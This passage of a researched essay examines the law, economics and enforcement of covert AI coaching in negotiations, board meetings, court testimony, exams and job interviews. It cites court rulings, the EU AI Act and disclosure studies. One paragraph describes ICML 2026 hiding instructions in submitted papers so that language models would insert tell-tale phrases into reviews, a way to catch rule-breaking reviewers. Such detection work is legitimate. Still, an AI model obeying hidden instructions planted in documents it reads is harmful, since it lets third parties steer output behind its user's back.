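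The case for allowing hidden advice is stronger in ordinary commercial bargaining. Negotiators already train themselves to hide hesitation, and nobody thinks they owe it to the other side to show it. A tool that listens to everything raises a more serious worry, but that worry is about recording and would remain if the tool gave no advice. The case is weaker when the parties have promised to meet without advisers, as two owners of a business might do to settle a quarrel, or when one of them has asked a direct question and received a false answer. In both cases, that person is relying on something they were told, not just on a guess about how other people negotiate.

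### Directors and their own judgement

A director who secretly takes advice may wrong the company more than they wrong the other directors, because directors owe their duties to the company under section 170 of the UK Companies Act 2006. Section 173 requires directors to exercise independent judgement, but they can still take advice. A director who reads AI-generated objections to an acquisition, weighs them and votes against the deal has exercised independent judgement, but one who repeats the objections and follows the AI's recommendation without considering whether it is right probably hasn't.

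Using the tool openly would not change the two directors' positions under section 173, because dependence on the tool is what breaches the duty. That dependence could also breach section 174, which requires reasonable care, skill and diligence. Secrecy still matters in practice, because a chair who doesn't know about the tool cannot ask a director to explain the reasoning behind the advice.

Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, fully protects directors from liability for relying in good faith on an expert's advice under section 141(e) of its General Corporation Law. But the expert has to be a "person" whom the director reasonably believes to be competent and whom the company selected with reasonable care, and the advice must have been presented to the company.

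A director's secret chatbot seems to fail nearly every test for reliance. The company didn't select it, nobody presented its advice to the company, and a program probably isn't a person for this purpose. A human coach the director hired privately would also fail the selection and presentation tests. If the company's financial adviser uses an AI model and then presents its own report to the board, the directors can normally rely on that report.

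Losing this protection doesn't make a director liable. In Delaware, a breach of the duty of care requires gross negligence, and many companies' charters rule out damages even for gross negligence. A director who checked the AI's advice against the board papers would face little risk of liability, but one who ignored the papers and followed a hidden prompt would have trouble justifying that choice.

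The clearest problem in a boardroom is confidentiality. A director may not pass the company's secrets to an outsider without authority, and a tool that transcribes the meeting on another company's servers passes them on continuously. If the company is listed and the board is discussing an unannounced takeover, the director may also breach British or EU market abuse rules, which restrict disclosing inside information. The risk is much lower if the company has approved the tool under a contract that keeps the data confidential. A program that runs entirely on the director's laptop sends nothing to a supplier, but it may still create a transcript the company doesn't control.

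### When the chats become evidence

A director's chats with an AI can become evidence if someone sues the company. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, federal judge Jed Rakoff (2026) of New York ruled in February 2026 on whether prosecutors could see a defendant's chats with an AI, a question he described as new nationwide. Heppner, a former executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to work out possible defences after learning that he was a target of the investigation. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording those chats when they searched his home. His lawyers argued that prosecutors should not see them.

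Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found that the chats failed at least two parts of that test:

- Claude is not a lawyer.
- The chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect what users typed, train models on it and disclose it to third parties, including government authorities.
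- Heppner had not used Claude to obtain legal advice from his lawyers, who had never told him to use it. Rakoff thought this point was closer than the others.

The chats did not become privileged when Heppner later gave them to his lawyers. Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed in anything his lawyers told him, he had given up the privilege for that information.

The work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation, did not help Heppner either. In Rakoff's view, it is meant to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner had used Claude on his own. If his lawyers had directed him to, Claude might have counted as their agent. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out that the decision also leaves open how courts would treat non-public AI tools, tools with different privacy policies, and a lawyer's own use of AI.

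Earlier in the year, a federal court in Michigan reached a different result in a civil case where someone without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to prepare the case. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* identifies it as Warner v Gilbarco and says the ruling protected AI-assisted work product. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the work-product doctrine in federal civil cases covers material that a party prepares without a lawyer. Neither ruling binds other American courts.

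Neither ruling gives a coached director much protection. The work product doctrine would usually not apply, because an ordinary board meeting is not preparation for a lawsuit. The director's prompts are also not messages to a lawyer, which weakens any claim of attorney-client privilege. If the prompts quote the company lawyer's advice, the company may have to argue that one director had no authority to give up its privilege.

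Since 2025, a Delaware shareholder's right to inspect the company's books before suing has mostly covered formal records such as minutes and board papers, so it may not cover AI chats. Once a lawsuit is under way, each side can demand a much wider range of relevant documents, including a director's notes. In British employment tribunals, the documents a party has to disclose are likely to include prompts, uploaded files and the AI's answers, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

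A coaching tool's transcript could do more damage than its advice. It may contain every doubt the directors expressed about an acquisition, along with a prompt such as "How do I avoid answering the question about debt?", even if the minutes record only that the board discussed the deal and approved it. Deleting the record once a lawsuit is likely can bring separate penalties.

### Witnesses giving evidence

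The strictest rule applies in court, where nobody may feed answers to a witness during testimony. The Oneta case showed that a court can reject all the evidence of a witness who had hidden help, even if it doesn't identify the coach. Such help mainly harms the court and the opposing party, who loses a genuine cross-examination, but it also harms the party who called the witness if the evidence is worthless.

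England also restricts witness preparation. Lawyers may explain the courtroom and let witnesses practise on an invented case, but they may not rehearse the actual evidence. Bond Solon's *The ethics of using technology in witness preparation*, from a company that sells such training, calls the permitted kind "familiarisation". American lawyers have more freedom and often rehearse likely questions with their witnesses. Both countries restrict consultation once testimony begins. English barristers may not discuss the case with a witness who is giving evidence unless the court or the other side allows it. In Perry v. Leeke (1989), the US Supreme Court held that even a criminal defendant has no constitutional right to consult a lawyer while testifying.

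Phones and video links made this rule easier to break well before AI coaching existed. In 2021 the Florida Supreme Court suspended the lawyer Derek James for 91 days because he had texted a witness during a telephone deposition, telling the witness how to answer. The opposing lawyer heard typing and objected. She later received some of the messages, which James had sent her by mistake.

The ban on lawyers coaching witnesses would not apply to a witness who secretly consulted a chatbot with no lawyer involved. The judge could still reject the evidence, order the party to pay costs or, in a serious case, begin contempt proceedings. For clarity, a judge can tell the witness at the start that they may not receive help from any person or device.

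Rules for remote hearings increasingly require precautions against improper influence on witnesses. The International Bar Association's rules of evidence, which many arbitrators follow, have provided for a protocol to prevent it since 2020. In practice, lawyers often agree that the witness will name everyone present, show the room on camera, and close all messages and documents except the ones under discussion. A protocol that mentions only "other persons" should now mention AI as well.

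Ashurst's *The wrong type of legal spectacles* describes a proposal by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England. A witness's lawyers would have to declare that AI was not used to generate the content of a trial statement or to strengthen, dilute or rephrase the evidence. The proposal doesn't cover live answers, but it would still help a cross-examiner, because a statement in the witness's own words gives the court a fair sample of how they normally express themselves.

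### Consent to being recorded

Letting software listen to a conversation may be illegal even where taking advice is allowed. American federal law lets people record their own conversations, or let someone else intercept them, without telling the other participants, unless they do so to commit a crime or a civil wrong such as fraud. About a dozen states, including California, Illinois and Washington, generally require everyone's consent to record a private conversation.

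In California, people who are secretly recorded in a confidential conversation can sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual losses, whichever is greater. If a director secretly recorded a meeting with nine colleagues and all nine sued successfully, the damages would total at least $45,000. The colleagues would not have to prove that the AI's advice influenced the board's vote.

The lawsuit Ambriz v. Google deals with a form of live coaching. People who had phoned companies such as Verizon and Hulu complained that Google's software had listened to their calls, transcribed them and suggested replies to the human agents, and that nobody had told them. In February 2025 a federal judge in California allowed the case to go ahead. She held that Google could count as an outside listener if it was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its AI models, even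 if it never did. The decision concerned only whether the claim could proceed, but the same argument would apply to many coaching products.

Makers of AI notetakers, which join online meetings and write summaries, have faced similar suits. In Brewer v. Otter.ai, filed in California in August 2025, a man who had no account with Otter alleged that its notetaker had recorded him without his consent and that the company used such recordings to train its software. Notetakers often appear in the list of participants, so their makers can argue that people knew about them and stayed, which the maker of a hidden coaching tool could hardly argue.

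A program that converts speech to text and immediately deletes the audio may not count as recording under some definitions, but it could still count as eavesdropping or interception. A program that reads only the user's screen raises fewer problems. Having a human coach listen through an open phone line may be illegal in a state that requires everyone's consent, even if nobody records the conversation.

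European law focuses more on the use of personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company whose negotiator feeds the other side's voice into an AI tool must have a legal basis and must normally tell the person what it is collecting and why. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities. In Germany, secretly recording private speech is also a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison. So a European negotiator may have no duty to reveal that they have an adviser, but their company must normally disclose that software is processing the conversation. That disclosure would usually expose the coaching too.

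### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Article 50(1) requires a company that provides an AI system to design it so that people who interact with it directly learn that it is an AI. This requirement does not cover people who talk to a covertly coached person, because they do not interact with the AI directly, even though they hear its ideas and perhaps its exact words.

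The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude cases in which a person passes on what the AI produced. Their example is a customer service agent who uses an AI tool to help communicate with customers. In coaching, the person being coached is the one who interacts directly with the AI, and they already know they are doing so.

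The Commission warns companies not to avoid the disclosure duty merely by giving a human the chance to intervene. A service that mixes AI replies with human ones must disclose the AI replies unless a human who is the main contact has properly reviewed and sent them. It would be a stretch to apply this to something a person says aloud, even when a candidate reads out every word without understanding it and so has hardly reviewed it. The warning is aimed at products that themselves communicate with the customer, and the duty falls on the software's provider, not on the candidate. However, the guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

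Article 50 contains three other duties. Some fall on the "deployer", the person or organisation using the AI system for anything other than purely personal, non-professional purposes.

| Duty | Who has it | Does it help someone talking to a coached person? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI (50(1)) | Provider | No, because a human passes on the advice |
| Put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated content (50(2)) | Provider | No, because the mark is lost when a person says the words |
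| Tell people that a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits (50(3)) | Deployer | Yes, if the coaching tool does this to them |
| Label deepfakes and some published texts (50(4)) | Deployer | No, because the speaker's face and voice are real |

The duty in Article 50(3) could matter in a negotiation. If a company's negotiator uses a tool that listens to the counterpart's voice, reports that they sound anxious and advises the negotiator to push, the company has to tell the counterpart that the system is in use. The company is the deployer even though an employee is wearing the earpiece. A tool that analyses only the words is not an emotion recognition system under the Act, because the definition requires biometric data such as the sound of a voice.

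It is less clear whether a job candidate who used the same tool on an interviewer would be a deployer, because looking for a job falls somewhere between personal and professional use. The Commission treats a student who uses AI for homework as a personal user, but anyone involved in an occupational activity as a professional one.

The Act is much stricter when the AI talks to the other person directly. The Commission expects an AI agent that negotiates a contract with a person to disclose that it is an AI and whom it represents. A freight company whose AI agent phones a driver to agree a rate must therefore make sure the driver knows both facts. If an employee makes the call and repeats the same AI's offers word for word, Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell the driver about the AI.

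## Whether a duty to disclose can be enforced

European law rarely requires people to disclose that AI is coaching them, but an organiser can require participants to say whether they are using it. Participants will comply out of self-interest only if hiding the coaching is likely to do them more harm than good.

### When hiding stops paying

Let *G* be what a person gains from hidden help, *F* the penalty for anyone flagged as coached, *p* the detection rate and *q* the false positive rate. A coached person gains *G* and loses *pF* on average. An honest person gains nothing and still loses *qF* on average. Honesty therefore pays only if

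(p − q)F > G

False positives weaken deterrence because someone who may be punished anyway has less to lose by cheating. If 30% of cheats are caught and no honest people are punished, the penalty must be more than 3.3 times the gain from cheating to deter it. If 20% of honest people are also punished, the penalty must be more than 10 times the gain. If the two rates are equal, as they were for the panels that questioned the boy and the professor, no penalty can deter cheating. The staff who reviewed the Twente exam recordings caught 1 of 6 cheats and wrongly suspected 1 of 24 honest students. The difference between those rates is one eighth, so the penalty would have to be more than eight times the gain, but this is only a rough estimate because the numbers are so small.

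Suppose a job is worth $20,000 more to a candidate than the next best option, and coaching raises the chance of an offer from 20% to 35%. The expected gain is 15% of $20,000, or $3,000. If the employer flags a candidate, it rejects them and ignores their later applications, which costs the candidate $5,000 on average. If the employer flags 30% of cheaters and 5% of honest candidates, cheating adds an expected cost of 25% of $5,000, or $1,250, which is less than the gain. To deter cheating, the penalty would have to exceed $12,000. One employer can hardly impose that on someone who doesn't work there. A blacklist shared by many employers could, but it would also penalize 5% of honest candidates.

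A duty to disclose is even harder to enforce in a one-off negotiation. Suppose hidden advice saves the buyer of a small business $10,000. The seller notices coaching 5% of the time, wrongly suspects 1% of honest buyers, and walks away from a deal worth $20,000 to the buyer whenever suspicious. Coaching raises the buyer's chance of losing the deal by four percentage points, an expected loss of $800. To deter the buyer, the penalty would have to exceed $250,000. The parties could write one that large into the contract, but English and American courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty far out of proportion to the interest it protects.

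The formula leaves out conscience, and it treats a higher chance of being caught as interchangeable with a harsher penalty. Research cited in *The effects of privacy-non-invasive interventions on cheating prevention and user experience* (Mukherjee, Rohles and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the chance of being caught deters students more than the severity of the punishment does.

Under a disclosure rule, a person can stay honest either by going without the help or by using it openly. *G* is then the gain from using it secretly compared with the better of those two choices. Anything that makes disclosure unpleasant can therefore make secret use more attractive.

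### When silence gives people away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that people may reveal unfavourable facts even without a duty to do so, as long as others can check what they say.

Suppose five candidates produced 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of their interview answers themselves. Each can prove their figure without expense or effort, and the employer prefers higher ones. If all five stay silent, the employer assumes the average, 60%, so the candidates at 100% and 80% do better by proving their figures. The average of those still silent is then 40%, so the candidate at 60% discloses, and then the candidate at 40% does too. Only the candidate at 20% has nothing to gain from disclosure, and the employer can now infer that figure from the candidate's silence.

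This argument fails when nobody can check the claim "I used no AI". An employer who finds no AI on a candidate's laptop can't rule out help from another device. Coached candidates can make the claim as easily as honest ones, so both do. If 10 of 100 candidates are coached and all 100 deny it, the chance that a candidate who denies it is coached is still 10%. The claim "I used AI" is easier to prove, for example with a transcript, but few candidates want to do so.

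The argument works better where the organiser can inspect people. An exam candidate who refuses a search at the door invites suspicion, because honest candidates have little to lose by agreeing. Employers could similarly let everyone choose between a remote interview and one in person. But a candidate may choose the remote one because of distance, disability or a sick child, so the choice would reveal much less than a refused search.

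### How many people disclose

The largest comparison of declared and estimated AI use comes from scientific publishing. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 leading journals. About 70% had an AI policy, which nearly always required disclosure, but AI-generated text increased about equally fast in journals with and without one. The study also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or 0.1%, disclosed AI help with writing.

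The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, but the estimated share of AI content was about 40 times as high. He and Bu loosely interpret this as one disclosure for every 40 papers that used AI, although their method estimates the amount of AI-generated content, not the number of papers containing it. They also looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgements sections, and some authors may have used AI only for light editing that their journal didn't ask them to declare. These factors probably don't explain most of the gap. About two thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with a policy, which is close to the share of journals that have one, so the policies may have had little effect on disclosure.

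Authors disclose far more when the organiser asks prominently. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) analysed papers from two computer science conferences. EMNLP let authors disclose in the paper or in a submission checklist, while ICLR encouraged a separate section and rejects papers that use AI extensively without saying so. A university course described in *Code Is Cheap. Show Me the Talk* (2026) instead gave students extra credit for disclosing.

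| Work submitted or published | Share that disclosed AI use |
|---|---|
| Papers in leading journals since 2023 | 0.1% |
| Papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 | 40% |
| Papers submitted to ICLR 2026 | 64% |
| Student projects with extra credit, first assignment | 66% |
| Student projects with extra credit, second assignment | 44% |

These figures are shares of all papers or projects, and nobody knows how many of the others used AI. Rewards and threats seem to help, but computer scientists may also be less embarrassed about using AI than other researchers.

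A high disclosure rate doesn't mean the disclosures are informative. At ICLR, 96.5% of the disclosure statements mentioned editing the text, which researchers surveyed by Mohapatra and Pruthi considered one of the uses least in need of disclosure. Only 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data, which the same researchers considered most in need of it. Editing is probably much more common than generating data, but it is also the safest use to admit. The same three-paragraph statement appeared word for word in 95 submissions, and a detector classified it as AI-generated.

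Students often ignore mandatory forms. King's Business School in London added a declaration of AI use to its coursework coversheet, and *Structuring Transparency* (2026) reports that 74% of students did not complete it. Kohli's *Disclosure or Disarray?* gives the 74% as a share of the students who had used AI. The difference matters because students who hadn't used AI may have seen no reason to fill in the form. In interviews, students said they feared the consequences, found the guidance unclear and saw inconsistent enforcement. Some felt that declaring AI use was like admitting to plagiarism. In a small survey of a law faculty cited in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026), 71% of 94 respondents said they don't disclose AI use in their work.

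Disclosure forms can also deter people from using AI in ways the rules allow. In British focus groups described in Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026), a languages student avoided AI partly because declaring it might affect her marks. A business student had to sign a statement that she hadn't used AI, though one of her tutors had encouraged using it as a guide. *Exploring Student Perception on Gen AI Adoption in Higher Education* (2026) points out that a declaration mainly collects information from people who follow the rules.

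### A ban that reviewers had agreed to

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested a stricter rule on the researchers who review its papers. Some reviewers could use AI for limited tasks, and others could not use it at all. Everyone under the ban had either chosen it or said they would accept it.

The organisers hid instructions in the papers telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 reviewers under the ban submitted reviews containing the phrases. Of these reviewers, 398 had their own papers under consideration, and the conference rejected 497 of those papers. A person checked every flagged review, and the organisers put the chance of even one false flag among all the reviews at 1 in 10,000.

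Many more reviewers broke the ban than were caught. Kim, Deng and colleagues later surveyed reviewers anonymously, excluding those the conference had caught (*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026). Of 732 respondents under the ban, 22.5% admitted using AI. About 10,900 reviewers worked under the ban, so if the respondents were typical, roughly 2,300 broke it without being caught. The trap would then have caught fewer than one in five offenders, or even fewer if some respondents hid their use.

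If a trap catches 18% of offenders and almost no one else, a penalty of about six times the gain should deter cheating. Losing a paper is probably worse than that for someone who saves a few hours of reviewing. But the 18% is an average, and someone who only asked an AI for help understanding the paper ran very little risk. The trap mainly caught people who gave the paper to an AI and pasted its answer into the review. The method was also public for most of the review period, so careful offenders could avoid it.

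The ban still changed how reviewers behaved. Among those randomly assigned to one of the two policies, a detector classified 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy. Of the surveyed reviewers who had not used AI and explained why, 62% mentioned the policy.

Peer reviewers work alone and in writing, so they are an imperfect model for people in a meeting. But hidden use seems to be common in workplaces too. Kim and colleagues cite a study of 48,340 people in which about half of employees said they had used AI in ways that broke their organisation's policy. More than half said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its output as their own.

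### The price of honesty

People who worry that others will trust them less if they disclose AI use have some reason to. *The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who did not. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, puts the number of participants at more than 5,000 and gives some of the results:

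| Who disclosed AI use | Who judged them | Drop in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Professors who used AI for grading | Students | 16% |
| Firms that used AI in advertisements | Investors | 18% |
| Graphic designers | Clients | 20% |

Another experiment looked at a job applicant who had written a cover letter with AI. The penalty for disclosing AI use remained when people said they had used it only for proofreading or that a human had checked its work. It also remained when disclosure was mandatory, so an organiser can't remove it just by making everyone disclose.

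Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. This gives people a reason to disclose, but only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose disclosure lowers trust by 20 points and exposure lowers it by 40. Hiding the help then loses less trust on average if the chance of exposure is below one half, and for covert live coaching it is usually far below that.

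Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), found the penalty again in a new experiment and a replication. Their explanation is that disclosure makes people's way of working seem unusual, their commitment to the work weaker and the result less authentically their own. If they are right, the penalty may shrink as AI use becomes normal.

Other researchers have found different effects. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers of research summaries rated them higher for trust and quality when the summaries disclosed how much AI had contributed. Without that information, readers looked for signs of AI, such as the word "delve", instead of judging the science. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reviews earlier studies and mentions penalties for disclosure in news, but both positive and negative effects in advertising. Disclosure may therefore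 do less harm when the audience already suspects AI and accepts its use. Many interviewers in 2026 don't accept the use of AI, although they often suspect it.

None of these experiments tested someone who disclosed live coaching at the start of a conversation. That disclosure could hurt the speaker more, because the counterpart would know that any sentence might come from the AI. It could also reveal something private. Mohapatra and Pruthi warn that authors who disclose AI translation may show reviewers that they are not native speakers, and a candidate who declares a memory aid may likewise reveal a disability.

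### What a promise achieves

A promise can reduce cheating even when nobody is likely to check it. In the experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues, 997 people in Britain took an online test with five reasoning questions. They received £2 for taking part and could earn another £15 by answering every question correctly. All had agreed beforehand not to look for help online.

The researchers had put the questions on three websites of their own, which gave each visitor a different wrong answer. When someone entered one of those answers in the test, the researchers could tell they had cheated, even if they had looked it up on another device. From the second question on, three of the four groups saw a short message asking them not to look for help. The message reminded them of the honour code, warned of punishment or said that someone was monitoring the test.

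| Message during the test | People | Share who cheated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 255 | 21.2% |
| Monitoring | 245 | 15.5% |
| Warning of punishment | 253 | 13.1% |
| Honour-code reminder | 244 | 11.9% |

The reminder halved the odds of cheating. The differences between the three messages could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that an appeal to honour works better than a threat. Two earlier studies that Mukherjee and colleagues cite found that warnings worked better than an honour code, and a third found that a reminder and a warning worked best together.

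More than a fifth of the people who saw no message broke a promise they had made minutes earlier. A promise at the start therefore prevented less cheating than a promise followed by a reminder when people were tempted to cheat. The true rates of cheating may be higher, because the trap could not catch anyone who got help elsewhere. But most people apparently stayed honest, even though cheating seemed to offer £15 at little risk. A calculation based only on *G* and *F* would not lead us to expect that.

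An interviewer could easily repeat the rule just before the hardest questions. The effect might be smaller when a job is at stake instead of £15, and nobody seems to have tested such reminders with live coaching.

### Where a rule can be enforced

A disclosure rule is enforceable if someone can inspect the participants and take something valuable from an offender. Repeated meetings help because they provide more chances to notice coaching and give the offender a relationship to lose.

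| Setting | Who can inspect | Do the parties meet again? | What an offender can lose | Status of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam in a test centre | Exam body, by search | Often | The result, the qualification | Enforceable |
| Chess over the board | Arbiter, by search | Often | The title, the right to play | Enforceable, except against rare hints |
| Evidence in court | Judge, by order | Rarely | The case, costs | Largely enforceable |
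| Job interview in person | Employer, by looking | Only if hired | The offer, later the job | Partly enforceable |
| Remote job interview | Employer, through the camera | Only if hired | The offer, later the job | Mostly a norm |
| Board meeting | Chair, if directors agree | For years | The seat, colleagues' trust | A norm with strong social backing |
| Regular negotiations | Nobody | Often | Future business | A norm backed by self-interest |
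| One-off negotiation | Nobody | No | At most the deal | Only a norm |

Even in the first three settings, enforcement depends on the organiser using its powers, and proctors in test centres missed most of the phones that undercover candidates brought in.

When the same parties negotiate regularly, the risk of losing future deals takes the place of a fine. If the buyer in the earlier example expected to earn $300,000 from future deals with the seller, the expected cost of coaching would rise from $800 to $12,800, which is more than the $10,000 it saves. But this works only if the seller is willing to end a profitable relationship over a suspicion, and many sellers would not be.

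Because a board meets repeatedly, its members also get more chances to notice coaching. If colleagues have a 5% chance of noticing a coached director at each meeting, they have a 64% chance of noticing at least once in 20 meetings. But if they wrongly suspect an honest director in 1% of meetings, that director has an 18% chance of being suspected at least once over the same 20 meetings. Punishing directors for a single suspicion would therefore be unfair to many honest ones.

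Even when a rule is only a norm, people learn from it what others expect, which was enough for many of the ICML reviewers. The rule also makes a later lie punishable, because a signed false denial gives the employer a better case if the coaching comes to light after a year, perhaps because the person boasts about it or their chats come out in a lawsuit. The disclosure question should cover any person or software giving advice during the conversation, since someone with a human coach could truthfully deny using AI.

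If an organiser bans AI and then asks people whether they are using it, almost everyone will say no, because anyone who says yes will be excluded. To learn who is using AI, the organiser must allow some kinds of use. Jeannie Marie Paterson, a professor at the University of Melbourne whom Kohli quotes, argues that a disclosure should not be the only basis for punishing a student, because that would leave students who hide their use better off than students who admit it.

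Even a disclosure rule that is only a norm puts honest people at a disadvantage, because they give up the help or accept less trust while dishonest people keep the advantage. The disadvantage is smallest where coaching brings little benefit, as in the trading experiment with live AI advice. It is larger in interviews with stock questions, where an honest candidate may lose the job to a secretly coached one.

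### Duties for the makers of the tools

A legislator could put the duty on the companies that sell coaching software instead of the people who use it. A few companies are easier to supervise than millions of conversations, and a regulator can take away their revenue. The law could require the software to show a notice, such as an entry in a video call's participant list, or to keep a log of when it ran and what it suggested.

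A notice would work during the event and wouldn't depend on the user's honesty. It would be most effective against casual users, who use whatever product is easiest to find. But it would only appear in meetings the software can reach. In a physical room or on an ordinary phone call, the counterpart would have no screen to see it on. A notice that always appeared would also expose people who use a prompting tool because of a disability, so the law would need an exception, which others could abuse.

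A court or an employer investigating a suspicion could ask for a log long after the event, which would raise the chance of exposure. The log could prove that someone had help, but not that they had none, since they may have used another tool. It would also hold the words of people who never agreed to a recording, and someone would have to decide who may read it and when the company must delete it. Some respondents to Kim and colleagues' survey suggested that the conference itself should provide an approved AI tool with a log, but this would document AI use only by reviewers who chose that tool.

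The main objection to both duties is that open models let people evade them. Anyone who can modify a freely available program, such as the in-ear assistant of Chen and colleagues, can remove the notice and the log. A company abroad may ignore the law. General chatbots are also a problem, because one running in voice mode on a second phone doesn't detect whether its user is practising for an interview or sitting in one. A law limited to dedicated coaching tools would not cover more than half of the cheating methods that Fabric detected, even if nobody switched away from those tools.

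Legislators could instead regulate how companies sell the tools. Some countries have made it a crime to sell students finished coursework, and England also bans advertising for such services. A similar ban on promoting software as undetectable in interviews or exams would make the tools harder to find and remove the suggestion that using them is normal, though it would not stop a determined user. A regulator could enforce the ban by reading the advertisements.

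## Allowing the help and redesigning the event

An organiser that can't enforce a ban on live help can allow it and change what the event measures or how it reaches a decision. Professional tennis, correspondence chess and some software employers have tried this, with very different results.

### Coaching in tennis

Professional tennis long banned coaching in most individual matches, but coaches signalled from the stands anyway. After the 2018 US Open final, Serena Williams's coach, Patrick Mouratoglou, admitted doing so and said all coaches did.

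Trials of legal coaching in tennis began in 2017, and from 2023 they covered all four Grand Slam tournaments and both main professional tours. The International Tennis Federation (ITF), which writes the sport's rules, then changed them to let the body in charge of each event allow off-court coaching from 1 January 2025. The ITF's *Off-court coaching to be allowed from 2025* (2024) gives several reasons for the change. Umpires would spend less effort policing coaches, and fewer decisions would depend on their opinion of what a gesture meant. The ITF also expected the change to help players develop and to make tennis fairer.

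According to Stuart Miller, a senior ITF official, players found the trials interesting, coaches thought their profession gained standing, and umpires could concentrate on the match. The announcement gives no figures on whether coaching changed who won. Taylor Fritz, then ranked sixth in the world, objected that off-court coaching would ruin the strategic and mental contest between two individuals, as Nukta's *Fritz unhappy with ITF decision to allow off-court coaching* reports.

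Tennis coaches may advise only between points. They may speak only when the player is at their end of the court, and must otherwise use hand signals. In Australian competitions they must also stay in designated seats, and a player may receive a penalty if their coach keeps distracting the opponent, according to Tennis Australia's *2025 Australian Competitive Play Summary of Rule Changes* (2024). Officials still have to enforce rules on where coaches sit and when they speak, but breaches of these are easier to judge than what a gesture meant.

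Tennis could allow advice with little harm to the contest because the player still has to hit the ball. A candidate in an interview has much less left to do once someone else has supplied the words.

### When everyone has the same adviser

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines. The forum post *32nd ICCF WC statistics* counts the draws in the world championship final that ended in 2022. The 2025 and 2026 editions of Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* cover the next two finals.

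| Final | Games | Draws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32nd, 2020–2022 | 136 | 119 | 88% |
| 33rd, 2022–2025 | 136 | 126 | 93% |
| 34th, still running in 2026 | about 57 finished of 105 | all so far | 100% |

Wins are even rarer than these shares suggest. In the 32nd final, one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. In the 33rd, all ten wins resulted from the sudden death of a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov, and ten people shared the title. Without those two players' games, 97% of the games in the 32nd final and every game in the 33rd were draws.

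*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), written by the winner of the 32nd final, describes how the human contribution shrank. A few years earlier, Edwards could still win by finding strong moves that engines had overlooked, but neural-network engines largely ended that. Edwards won only two games in the final, one of them because of a clerical error. In the 1960s, Hans Berliner had won the title with 12 more wins than losses.

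Chess seems to be a draw when both sides play well, so giving both players equally good advice pushes nearly every game towards a draw. But an employer whose candidates all gave equally good AI answers would still have to choose one, and the choice would depend on whatever differences remained, such as a slip of the tongue or a more expensive subscription.

The ICCF's Rules Committee discussed a separate division without engines, but the idea did not win majority support, according to the *Report of the Rules Director*. Such a ban would be very hard to enforce in games played at home over many months. Organisers have instead tried to make draws more informative. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, describes a test tournament of 78 games in which a win scores 5–0, a draw with more material on one side scores 3–1 and an even draw scores 2–2. Another experiment starts games from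 unbalanced openings, which should produce more wins. But if each pair plays the same opening from both sides, two well-advised players may win one game each.

Many people still enjoy correspondence chess. Tani reports that in 2026 entries were stable for the championship as a whole and rose 23% for its preliminary stage. But the 34th final started with 15 players because the organisers couldn't find 17 who were qualified and willing.

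### Coding interviews with AI

Employers disagree about whether to allow AI help in interviews. In a 2026 survey by CoderPad, which sells software for coding interviews, 34% of hiring leaders said they didn't allow AI in interviews and assessments. Demir (2026), in *Coding Interviews Should Evaluate AI Collaboration*, cites the figure but warns that a vendor's survey is not a precise measure of the industry.

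The design-software company Canva expects engineering candidates to use AI in interviews. Newton explains in *Yes, You Can Use AI in Our Interviews. In fact, we insist* that AI tools solved Canva's old questions in seconds and that policing their use was becoming harder. The company replaced those questions with less clearly defined tasks, such as building a control system for takeoffs and landings at a busy airport.

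In October 2025, Meta began replacing one of its two coding rounds with an AI-assisted one and kept the other free of AI, according to *Google's AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026) by Exponent, a firm that prepares candidates for interviews. An internal Meta message quoted in CIOTechOutlook's *Meta Lets Candidates Use AI in Interviews, Reflects SV Trend* says that the new format is closer to real work and "makes LLM-based cheating less effective". Google, GitLab and Jane Street were still trying out or planning their formats in 2026, according to Exponent's guide, GitLab's *AI-Native Hiring Working Group* and Jane Street's *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)*.

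| Employer | AI that candidates use | What interviewers assess |
|---|---|---|
| Canva | Their own choice of tools | Handling an unclear problem, correcting AI code, taking responsibility for the result |
| Meta | A choice of models in a chat window that can't edit files | Problem solving, code quality, verification, communication |
| Google (pilot) | Google's own model, Gemini | Prompting, checking output, debugging |
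| GitLab (proposal) | GitLab's assistant, on loan to every candidate | Design judgement, clear instructions, testing |
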